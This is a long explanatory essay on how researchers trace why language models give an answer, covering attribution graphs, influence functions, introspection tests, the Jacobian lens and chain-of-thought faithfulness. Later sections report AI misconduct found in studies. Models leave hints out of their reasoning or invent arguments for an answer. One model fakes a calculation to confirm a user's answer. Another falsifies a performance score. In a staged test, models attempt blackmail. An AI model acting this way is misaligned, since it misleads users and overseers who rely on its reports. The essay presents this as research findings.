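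Even a short question can produce millions of arrows. To find the important ones, the researchers first ignore the plus and minus signs and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the arrows along it, and a node's influence on the answer is the total over all paths. If *A* now stands for the table of rescaled arrows, then *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ paths of three, and so on:

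$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.5 of the input to the output token, that path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct arrow of 0.1 from "Texas" to the output would raise the total influence of "Texas" on the output to 0.4. The researchers then delete the nodes and arrows with the least influence. With the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

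The result can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so a person reads the texts that activate each feature, writes labels, and gathers related features into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Talk of "clusters" in a model can therefore mislead. For example, the Texas cluster that Lindsey and colleagues refer to is a set of features they grouped by hand to explain one answer.

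The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether it also describes the original model, researchers change the activations of a group of features in the original while it processes the question. If the graph is right, the output and the features that depend on that group should change, while features on separate paths should stay roughly the same.

### The Dallas question

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for "Dallas" activate features related to Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that the researchers named "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly through another group that promotes that word.

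The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the graph is right, the model first identifies the state, then the capital. But the graph also has an arrow directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Dallas and Austin presumably often appear together in text, so the model could have learned a direct link between them. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

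The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to continue the sentence with something other than a capital.

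These results fit two separate paths that meet near the output. They don't quite show that the "Texas" features represent the state, since those features might just be a step that always leads to "Austin". Replacing the features is a better test. The researchers gave the model the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the corresponding California features. Then, on the Dallas sentence, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

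This shows that the later part of the calculation can take a state as input and produce its capital. We wouldn't expect this if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. Replacement features that didn't represent US states sometimes needed a stronger push, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this calculation.

The labels simplify a good deal. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in the state, which has little to do with this question. Another feature makes "Austin" less likely when it is the probable next word. The researchers suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know exactly what these features do or why they are common only in late layers.

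### The same question in plain neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. Arora and colleagues did a similar analysis on the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and published their code. They looked for circuits, the small sets of components that produce a behaviour, among the model's own neurons instead of training a transcoder.

They tested the method on grammar, using the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent", it should prefer "is". The researchers scored each neuron's contribution to this preference and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set every other neuron to its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

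$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here *m* is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, and "nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and kept everything else. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the model's preference for the right verb form.

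About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier studies had found neurons less suitable partly because those studies measured a layer's output, after the layer had added its neurons' vectors together. Measuring the neurons' activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from scoring contributions more accurately, by replacing the network's curved functions with straight-line approximations that hold for the text being studied. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

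Arora and colleagues tested a model on questions like the one about Dallas. When they changed the neurons behind a single step, such as the step from the city to its state, the model's answer changed. This supports the earlier result with a different company's model and a method that uses the network's own neurons instead of a trained stand-in. The method therefore needs no error terms, but it still holds attention fixed when it scores contributions, as the transcoder method does.

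### Association or inference

Many people describe language models as systems that repeat patterns from their training text and only look as if they reason. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues defended a careful version of this view in 2025, arguing that models generate text from learned patterns and that the text resembles reasoning largely because people put their own reasoning into the training text. They focused mainly on abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms.

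The Dallas experiments are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view, in which a model recalls a whole sentence or links "Dallas" directly to "Austin". The model represents a state that the prompt doesn't mention and uses it to choose a capital. When that represented state is changed, the capital changes to match. If a person worked out the state and then its capital, we would normally call it a small inference.

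Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in poetry. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". So although the model was trained to predict the next token, it had prepared a word several tokens ahead and chosen the earlier words to fit it. The researchers found such planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder has no feature for some words.

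But Floridi and colleagues can accept most of this. Each step in the Dallas trace is a learned association, first from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Chaining them doesn't involve checking either one. If training had linked Dallas to Oklahoma, the same circuit would presumably produce "Oklahoma City" just as readily. The shortcut also shows that direct association contributes to this answer.

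Mixtures like this are common. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one path from "Michael Jordan" to basketball and another from "sport" that promoted basketball, football and other sports. Lindsey and colleagues report several parallel paths for almost every prompt they examined. They also cite earlier studies that found two-step recall for some questions but not others. In some of the failures, the model completed the first step too late in the network, after the layers it needed for the second step had already run.

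The dispute therefore depends partly on what "inference" means. This model did infer if the word means using an intermediate result that isn't in the text. If inference requires comparing rival explanations and testing them against evidence, the Dallas question can't settle the dispute, because it has only one sensible answer and involves no evidence. Testing Floridi and colleagues' claim about abduction would require traces of questions where the model has to choose between explanations. Their advice to check a model's output, because the model may not have verified it, is sound under either definition.

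### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas graph is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms are one reason for the failures. They contribute to other nodes, but nobody can say what they represent or what caused them. In one example, someone uses scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph cannot show how the model recognised the request. The problem is smaller in typical text. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a "replacement score", the share of influence on the answer that runs from the input tokens entirely through features. It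 was 0.61 for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model.

The copied attention patterns cause a different kind of gap, because a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that was active on option B. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention calculation. In July 2025, Anthropic narrowed this gap by publishing a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add them to the graphs.

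By default, the graph includes only active features, so it can also miss features that matter because they are inactive. For example, a model may give an answer only because something suppressed its usual tendency to decline. There are tens of millions of inactive features, so researchers need a good idea of where to look.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in less than ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing that understanding takes longer. These times are for prompts where the method works. Each graph explains a single token, so at one to two hours per graph, a reply of 300 tokens would take 300 to 600 hours to trace. Nobody would trace every token, since many are predictable, but choosing which ones matter is a judgement about what needs explaining.

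### When several explanations fit

Sensible labels for a model's features don't show that the model has learned those concepts or uses them. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. On automated tests of how well a written description predicts a feature's activity, these features scored about as well as features from trained models. This happens because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, and a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe. The swap from Texas to California is much better evidence, because nobody could predict "Sacramento" from a description of a random network.

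Another difficulty is that the same model can give different lists of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. In a 2025 paper, they reported that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. The features also change with the size of the list. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided the contexts more finely. A researcher who wants "the feature for 'during'" therefore has to group several features together, and another researcher might group them differently.

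Graphs of the same answer can also show different steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph merges these repeated steps, so it doesn't show the mutual strengthening. If that strengthening does happen in the original model, the cross-layer graph describes a process the model didn't use.

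In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on small logical functions, using so few neurons that they could list and check every candidate explanation. Many different explanations passed the usual tests. One such function is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both procedures give the same answer in all four possible cases, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart.

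Interventions narrow down the possible explanations by testing the intermediate steps. The results for attribution graphs are good but uneven. Ameisen and colleagues predicted how much switching off one feature would change another, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.72. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer after that. The graphs are therefore most reliable for groups of features and nearby steps, and much less reliable for long chains of individual features.

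The main result for the Dallas question is therefore fairly secure. Any serious alternative explanation has to account for why inserting California features produces Sacramento, so it will probably include something that represents the state. Explanations could differ much more on which features make up that representation, how many steps come before and after it, and how much of the final score came through the shortcut.

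### Why the laboratories changed direction

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved away from this over the past year. It now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and on studying how models work at other levels of detail.

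Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what investigators need to find out. Claude and other AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to a particular act. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a less complete record of how they reached an answer. These needs lead to narrower questions than "how does this network work?" For example, an investigator might ask whether a model had represented its surroundings as a test when it broke a rule, and could answer that without a complete graph.

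Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to choosing problems directly and measuring progress on them. Disappointment with the tools played a larger part there. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model, and doubts that they learned much in the first half of the year. In another project, elaborate methods failed, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked.

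Neither team has concluded that the parts are useless. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes a new kind of sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic was developing in June 2026, that summarises a whole turn of a conversation. But the standard of success has changed. A tool that answers one question about one incident can be worth having, even if most of the network remains unexplained. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot said "Austin" is in much the same position as these investigators and doesn't need a theory of the whole model.

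### Which documents made the difference

An attribution graph doesn't explain how the model got its weights. To find out why the model links Dallas to Texas, researchers have to look at the training text. In principle, they could remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics.

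This method estimates how the score of "Austin" would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The document would have pushed the weights a little further in the direction that makes its own text more likely. This push, *d*, is a list with one number for each weight. A second list, *s*, shows how much the score of "Austin" rises when each weight increases slightly. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a first estimate of the document's effect on the score.

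Suppose a model has two weights and *s* is (2, 1). Document A pushes the weights by (3, −1), so its estimated effect is 6 − 1 = 5. Document B pushes them by (−1, 2), so its estimated effect is −2 + 2 = 0, and Document A looks much more important.

This estimate ignores all the other documents, which resist some changes more than others. Influence functions correct for it with a matrix *H*, which measures how quickly the error on the whole training set grows as the weights move:

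$$\text{influence} = s^{\top} H^{-1} d$$

Suppose changing the first weight worsens the model's predictions of the other documents ten times as much as an equal change to the second. Dividing the first product by 10 to account for this makes document A's influence 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and document B's −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. The ranking has reversed, and document A now appears to make "Austin" slightly less likely.

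For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential passages had fewer exact words in common with the question but were closer to it in meaning. Order still mattered a surprising amount. A passage that mentioned the first US president and then George Washington had a strong influence on a sentence with the same order, while a passage that put the name first had almost no influence on it. This is because the network learns by predicting what comes next, so the two passages train it to make different predictions.

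Studies have found only a partial overlap between the documents that most influence a factual answer and the documents that state the fact. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens for documents that influenced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights. Their influence method was best at finding documents that affected the answers, but an ordinary keyword search, which uses no information from the model, was better at finding documents that stated the facts.

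Many influential documents contained the fact. Others made an answer more likely in a general way, for instance by showing what kind of thing usually follows a certain phrase or by mentioning a common name often. The best document to cite for an answer may therefore have had little effect on the model, and the most influential one may be a poor citation. Influential documents and documents that stated the fact overlapped more as models became larger and trained on more text.

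In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues found another difference between how models recall facts and how they reason. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, using two models and a sample of 5 million training documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were largely different for each question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They tended to demonstrate a method, in a formula or a piece of code, and the same ones influenced the answers to many questions of the same type.

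This also bears on the dispute over inference, because it suggests that models can learn a procedure from examples and apply it to numbers those examples don't contain, although what they learned is still a pattern in text. In the graph for the Dallas question, the route through Texas should depend on documents that place Dallas in Texas and others that name Austin as the state capital, while the shortcut should depend on documents that mention the two cities together. Checking this would require Claude's training data, which Anthropic does not publish.

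### Matching the exact words

OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares a reply from one of the institute's Olmo models with the model's training text and highlights passages that appear there word for word. This is possible because the institute publishes its training data. The tool looks for the longest matches, keeps those made up of rarer words, and shows the training documents that contain them. An index lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds.

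Exact matching works well for finding copied text. If a model's apparently original joke or proof appears in the training set, the user can read the source. Matching can also show where a false claim may have come from, such as a forum post that the model repeated almost unchanged. The documents it finds are real, unlike some of the references that chatbots generate.

A match doesn't show that a document caused the reply, however, and the tool's developers warn against reading it that way. The words "the capital of Texas is Austin" must appear in many documents, and removing any one of those documents would probably not change the reply. A reply can also depend heavily on documents that share none of its phrases, as with the mathematical questions. If OLMoTrace finds no match, the model may have learned the same fact from other wording or combined several sources.

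### What an outsider can do

Someone using a commercial chatbot usually has neither the weights nor the training text, so they can't draw an attribution graph, calculate influence or search the training text. A web search may find a page that contains a sentence from the answer, but it can't show that the model was trained on that page.

They can still test how the answer depends on the question. For example, they could replace Dallas with Oakland, then with a small town that few documents would mention alongside its state capital. If the model keeps naming the right capital, simple memorisation is a less likely explanation. They could then write "Suppose Dallas were in Ohio" and see whether the answer changes to Columbus. They need to try each version several times, because sampling can change the reply. Some services also report token probabilities, which can reveal a shift too small to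 change the chosen word.

These tests show how the model handles a set of similar questions, but not which route it took on the original one, since a model with both a shortcut and a two-step path could pass them all. An outsider who needs to see the route can instead run an open model with the code that Arora and colleagues published, or ask an Olmo model the question and search its training text. Either method would explain only that model's answer. The commercial chatbot may reach its answer differently, even if the wording is the same.

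The easiest option is to ask the chatbot why it answered "Austin". It will almost always give a reason, which for this question will probably mention Texas.

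## Asking for an explanation in words

If Claude 3.5 Haiku explained "Austin" by saying that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, its explanation would match the attribution graph fairly well, though it would leave out the shortcut. That would be weak evidence that the model can observe its own processing, because a person who had never seen the graph would give the same explanation. To learn where such explanations come from, we need a case where the model's method differs from the one people usually describe.

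### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in two-digit addition. In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths combine near the output, and the model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

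The last-digit feature also fires in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore contributes to the calculation, and the researchers' label for it is more than a convenient reading of the graph.

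They then asked the model for the sum in a chat and asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the chat version contained the same features as before. A graph can miss steps, so this doesn't prove that the network does no carrying. But the explanation gives the method that schools teach and leaves out the rough estimate, which the graph does show.

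The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. Claude learned to explain addition by predicting text in which people explain it, and learned to add through whatever weight changes made the right number more likely. Training did not require the explanation to match the method.

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that accounts like this are not explanations, because an explanation has to reflect the mechanical process behind an output and the model's account is only more output. Sarkar calls such accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Sarkar argues that they can still help a reader think critically about an answer, as long as the reader doesn't mistake them for a description of the model.

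The argument fits the addition case well, but it works in general only if the model can't use its earlier calculation when it writes the explanation. A transformer can use it. While it writes "I added the ones", its attention heads can read information it computed while working out 95, provided that information comes from an earlier layer than the one reading it. So a model could in principle report on its own calculation, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

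### Reports that researchers can check

Testing such reports is hard because nobody knows in advance what the right report would be. Researchers get around this by adding a known concept to the model's activations. In experiments published in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told the model that a "thought" might have been injected into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been injected.

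*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the researchers added a vector for "lightning" to the activations while the model was reading the user's message, and the model later reported a thought about lightning. It did not write "lightning" elsewhere in the reply, so the injection didn't simply make it repeat the word at every opportunity. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in most trials.

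However, the researchers supplied the opening of the reply, in which the model claims to have detected a thought. The test therefore measures whether the model can name a thought more than whether it can notice one. With nothing injected, the model would still name a thought, most likely "elephant", much as a model made to explain a sum will give an explanation.

These experiments show that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, which is enough to counter Sarkar's general claim. But they don't support the explanation about carrying the one. Knowing which internal states a model can put into words would help tell which reports depend on the states they describe.

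### The Jacobian lens

In a July 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues drew on global workspace theory, the idea in neuroscience that the brain does most of its work unconsciously and makes a small part of it available for speech and deliberate thought. They looked for something similar in Claude by searching for internal states that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

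Earlier methods compared the running state in a middle layer directly with the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did with "Iron Man". This often gives gibberish in earlier layers, because they don't arrange information in the way the final layer does. The Jacobian lens first translates the state into the final layer's terms. The translation uses a matrix *J* for each layer ℓ:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

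Here *h* is the running state, *t* is a position in the text, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The fraction stands for a table of how much each number in the final state changes when a number in the earlier state changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 short texts. To read a state, they multiply it by the average table, rescale the result (norm), and compare it with the vector for each token in the vocabulary (*W*) to get a ranked list of words.

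The averaging matters because a state can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one sentence. Suppose that strengthening a certain pattern raises the score of "soccer" by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 in three texts, and changes the score of "the" by 2.1, −1.2 and −0.9. The average change is 0.5 for "soccer" and 0 for "the". The pattern has a large effect on "the" in each text, but only its effect on "soccer" is consistent across all three.

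In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens, and Claude answered "Soccer". To test whether this state caused the answer, the researchers measured how strongly the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors were present and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. Claude then answered "Rugby".

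At any one point in the text, the middle layers typically hold about 25 of these word vectors at levels above chance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a few dozen concepts and less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. That fraction is a share of variance, meaning how much the activations differ from their average. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the Hugging Face website, points out that variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information. The count of 25 is also generous, because many of the words overlap. When the model read a list of unrelated words, it held only about six of them at a time.

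This small set of word vectors influences the model's reports far more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's full internal pattern for various concepts and split each pattern into the part made of these vectors and the rest. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

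### Knowledge that the model uses but doesn't report

Much of what a model does bypasses the representations it can report on. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

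In another experiment, the model continued text whose lines were roughly equal in length, which required it to track how many characters each line contained. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers did not change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. When they replaced the forties with sixties, it answered 65.

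Asking a model a question can make it able to report information that it could not report before. This is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot to explain an answer, because the question comes after the answer. The explanation may include information that, in that form, played no part in producing the answer.

The lens also suggests why the model's account of adding 36 + 59 was wrong. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the result of each step (21, 42 and 49) at successively later layers. It doesn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. A model may therefore be able to report truthfully that it reached 21, but have only textbooks to draw on when it explains how it added. That would fit both sets of findings, although nobody has tested it on 36 + 59.

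### Does naming a capital use this set?

Two of the study's findings seem to conflict. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that Claude does without the reportable set, so changing the set should not affect simple recall. But when the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the set, the model gave Beijing as the capital of France, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent.

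Part of the answer is that the two findings come from different kinds of test. In one, the researchers removed the set's ten strongest word vectors at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to output. This shows whether a task needs the set, while a swap shows whether the set can influence the task. When the model has two routes to a fact, as with Austin and its shortcut, it can still answer after the removal even though a swap can change its answer.

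Suppose a direct route from "France" adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and the reportable set adds 4. Removing the set leaves "Paris" with 3, which is probably still the highest score. Swapping in "China" gives "Beijing" 4 against 3 for "Paris", so the answer changes. If the set had added only 2, the swap would not have changed the answer, but a swap at double strength would have given "Beijing" 4 and changed it.

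The researchers tried 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, each in several kinds of question. An ordinary swap produced the expected answer in 76 cases (about 40%), and a double-strength swap did so in 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the set to begin with. The France example is therefore one of the clearer successes.

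"Simple recall" is also too broad a description. Removing the set hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, or SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read. But it greatly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce facts from memory. Without the set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Recognising a fact seems to depend on the set much less than producing one does. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will use the set.

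### What outside researchers made of the study

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), specialists whom Anthropic invited to respond largely accept that some of Claude's internal states have a special role. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also point out that people often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes, and that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thought. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are more cautious. They find strong evidence for a set of reportable states but aren't yet convinced that these states form the unified system that the word "workspace" implies.

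Neel Nanda's contribution matters most for explaining answers because it includes an attempt to replicate the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The attempt reproduced the core findings, though some effects were weak. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. On questions that require two facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and the vectors for pairs like France and Paris were too closely related to separate the two steps.

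Nanda also suggests why some facts would bypass the shared set. When many parts of the network use a concept, storing it in one format they can all read is efficient. A concept that only one part produces and only one other part uses can instead be stored in a format private to those two parts. Such a concept could be essential to an answer and still never appear in the lens.

The method takes little enough computing that outsiders can try it on open models. *J-Space* describes a test on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens showed "spiders" as its top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. Only the company that runs a commercial chatbot can use the method on it.

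### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use it to produce the answer. But the model can also use information that isn't in the text.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could explain an answer without mentioning what had influenced it. In one test, they put worked examples before a multiple-choice question and arranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on the new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the pattern.

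Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. In some hints, a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. In others, the answer was hidden in the file's metadata or presented as information obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

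The hint appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in R1's 39% of the time. The rates were lower, at 20% and 29%, for more troubling hints, such as those involving unauthorised access. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a long, careful-looking argument is no sign that the reasoning is complete.

Even so, models trained to reason did better than models that weren't. James Chua and Owain Evans ran similar tests in 2025 and found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate depends on the cues and scoring used, which is why R1's was 39% in one study and 59% in the other.

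Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting any hints. They asked, for example, whether one river is longer than another, and then asked the same question with the rivers reversed. A model that answered "yes" to both contradicted itself, often after writing a plausible argument for each answer. They found signs of this kind of rationalisation in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, even though the same Claude model usually failed to mention hints. Omitting an influence and inventing an argument to suit an answer are different failures, and a low rate of one doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other.

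Later models still leave things out of what they write. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues report that the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained it. As the model wrote the false numbers, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens, although nothing in the surrounding text openly suggested deception.

Written reasoning can also state a model's suspicions openly. In a staged scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the model's reasoning stated that the situation was a test in 71% of runs. When the researchers removed the word vectors connected with testing, that share fell to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. This suggests that the stated suspicion had been influencing the behaviour. Nanda is wary of the result because removing the vectors also makes the model less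 likely to write words like "test", and not writing them may itself change how the model goes on to behave.

### Reasoning the answer depends on

How much to trust a model's written reasoning depends a good deal on whether the model needed it to reach the answer. A model can pick "A" because of a hint without writing anything, so it doesn't need the text around that choice. But it can't do a long calculation in a single pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this as the difference between reasoning that serves as computation and reasoning that rationalises. They found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read that reasoning.

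METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found much the same in 2025 when it altered the hint experiments to use hints that the model had to work out step by step before they were useful. The model's reasoning almost always showed it using the hint. The low rates that Chen and colleagues found therefore apply mainly to influences simple enough to affect an answer without being written down.

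Removing Claude's reportable set gives further evidence that a model can use written steps to do a calculation. The removal hurt Claude's performance on school-level maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Presumably the text held the intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess.

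In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The written reasoning looks like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach that one. When they suggested an answer to the square root problem, the model still got 8 as the square root of 64 and ended with the correct answer.

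A simple way to test whether a model needed its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after someone deletes half the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on that half. A changed answer is somewhat less informative, because an answer that follows from the written steps can still rest on a hint that determined which steps the model wrote, as with the cosine.

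As models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, the reasoning they do write also becomes a less complete record of how they reached an answer. Users often see only a summary of it.

### A second model that describes the first

A different approach is to train another model to read the activations and describe them in full sentences. Sentences could show how "spider" and "legs" are related, whereas the Jacobian lens produces only a list of separate words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train such a model without knowing the right descriptions.

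Their system has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If it succeeds, the text must have contained a good deal of the information in the activation. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

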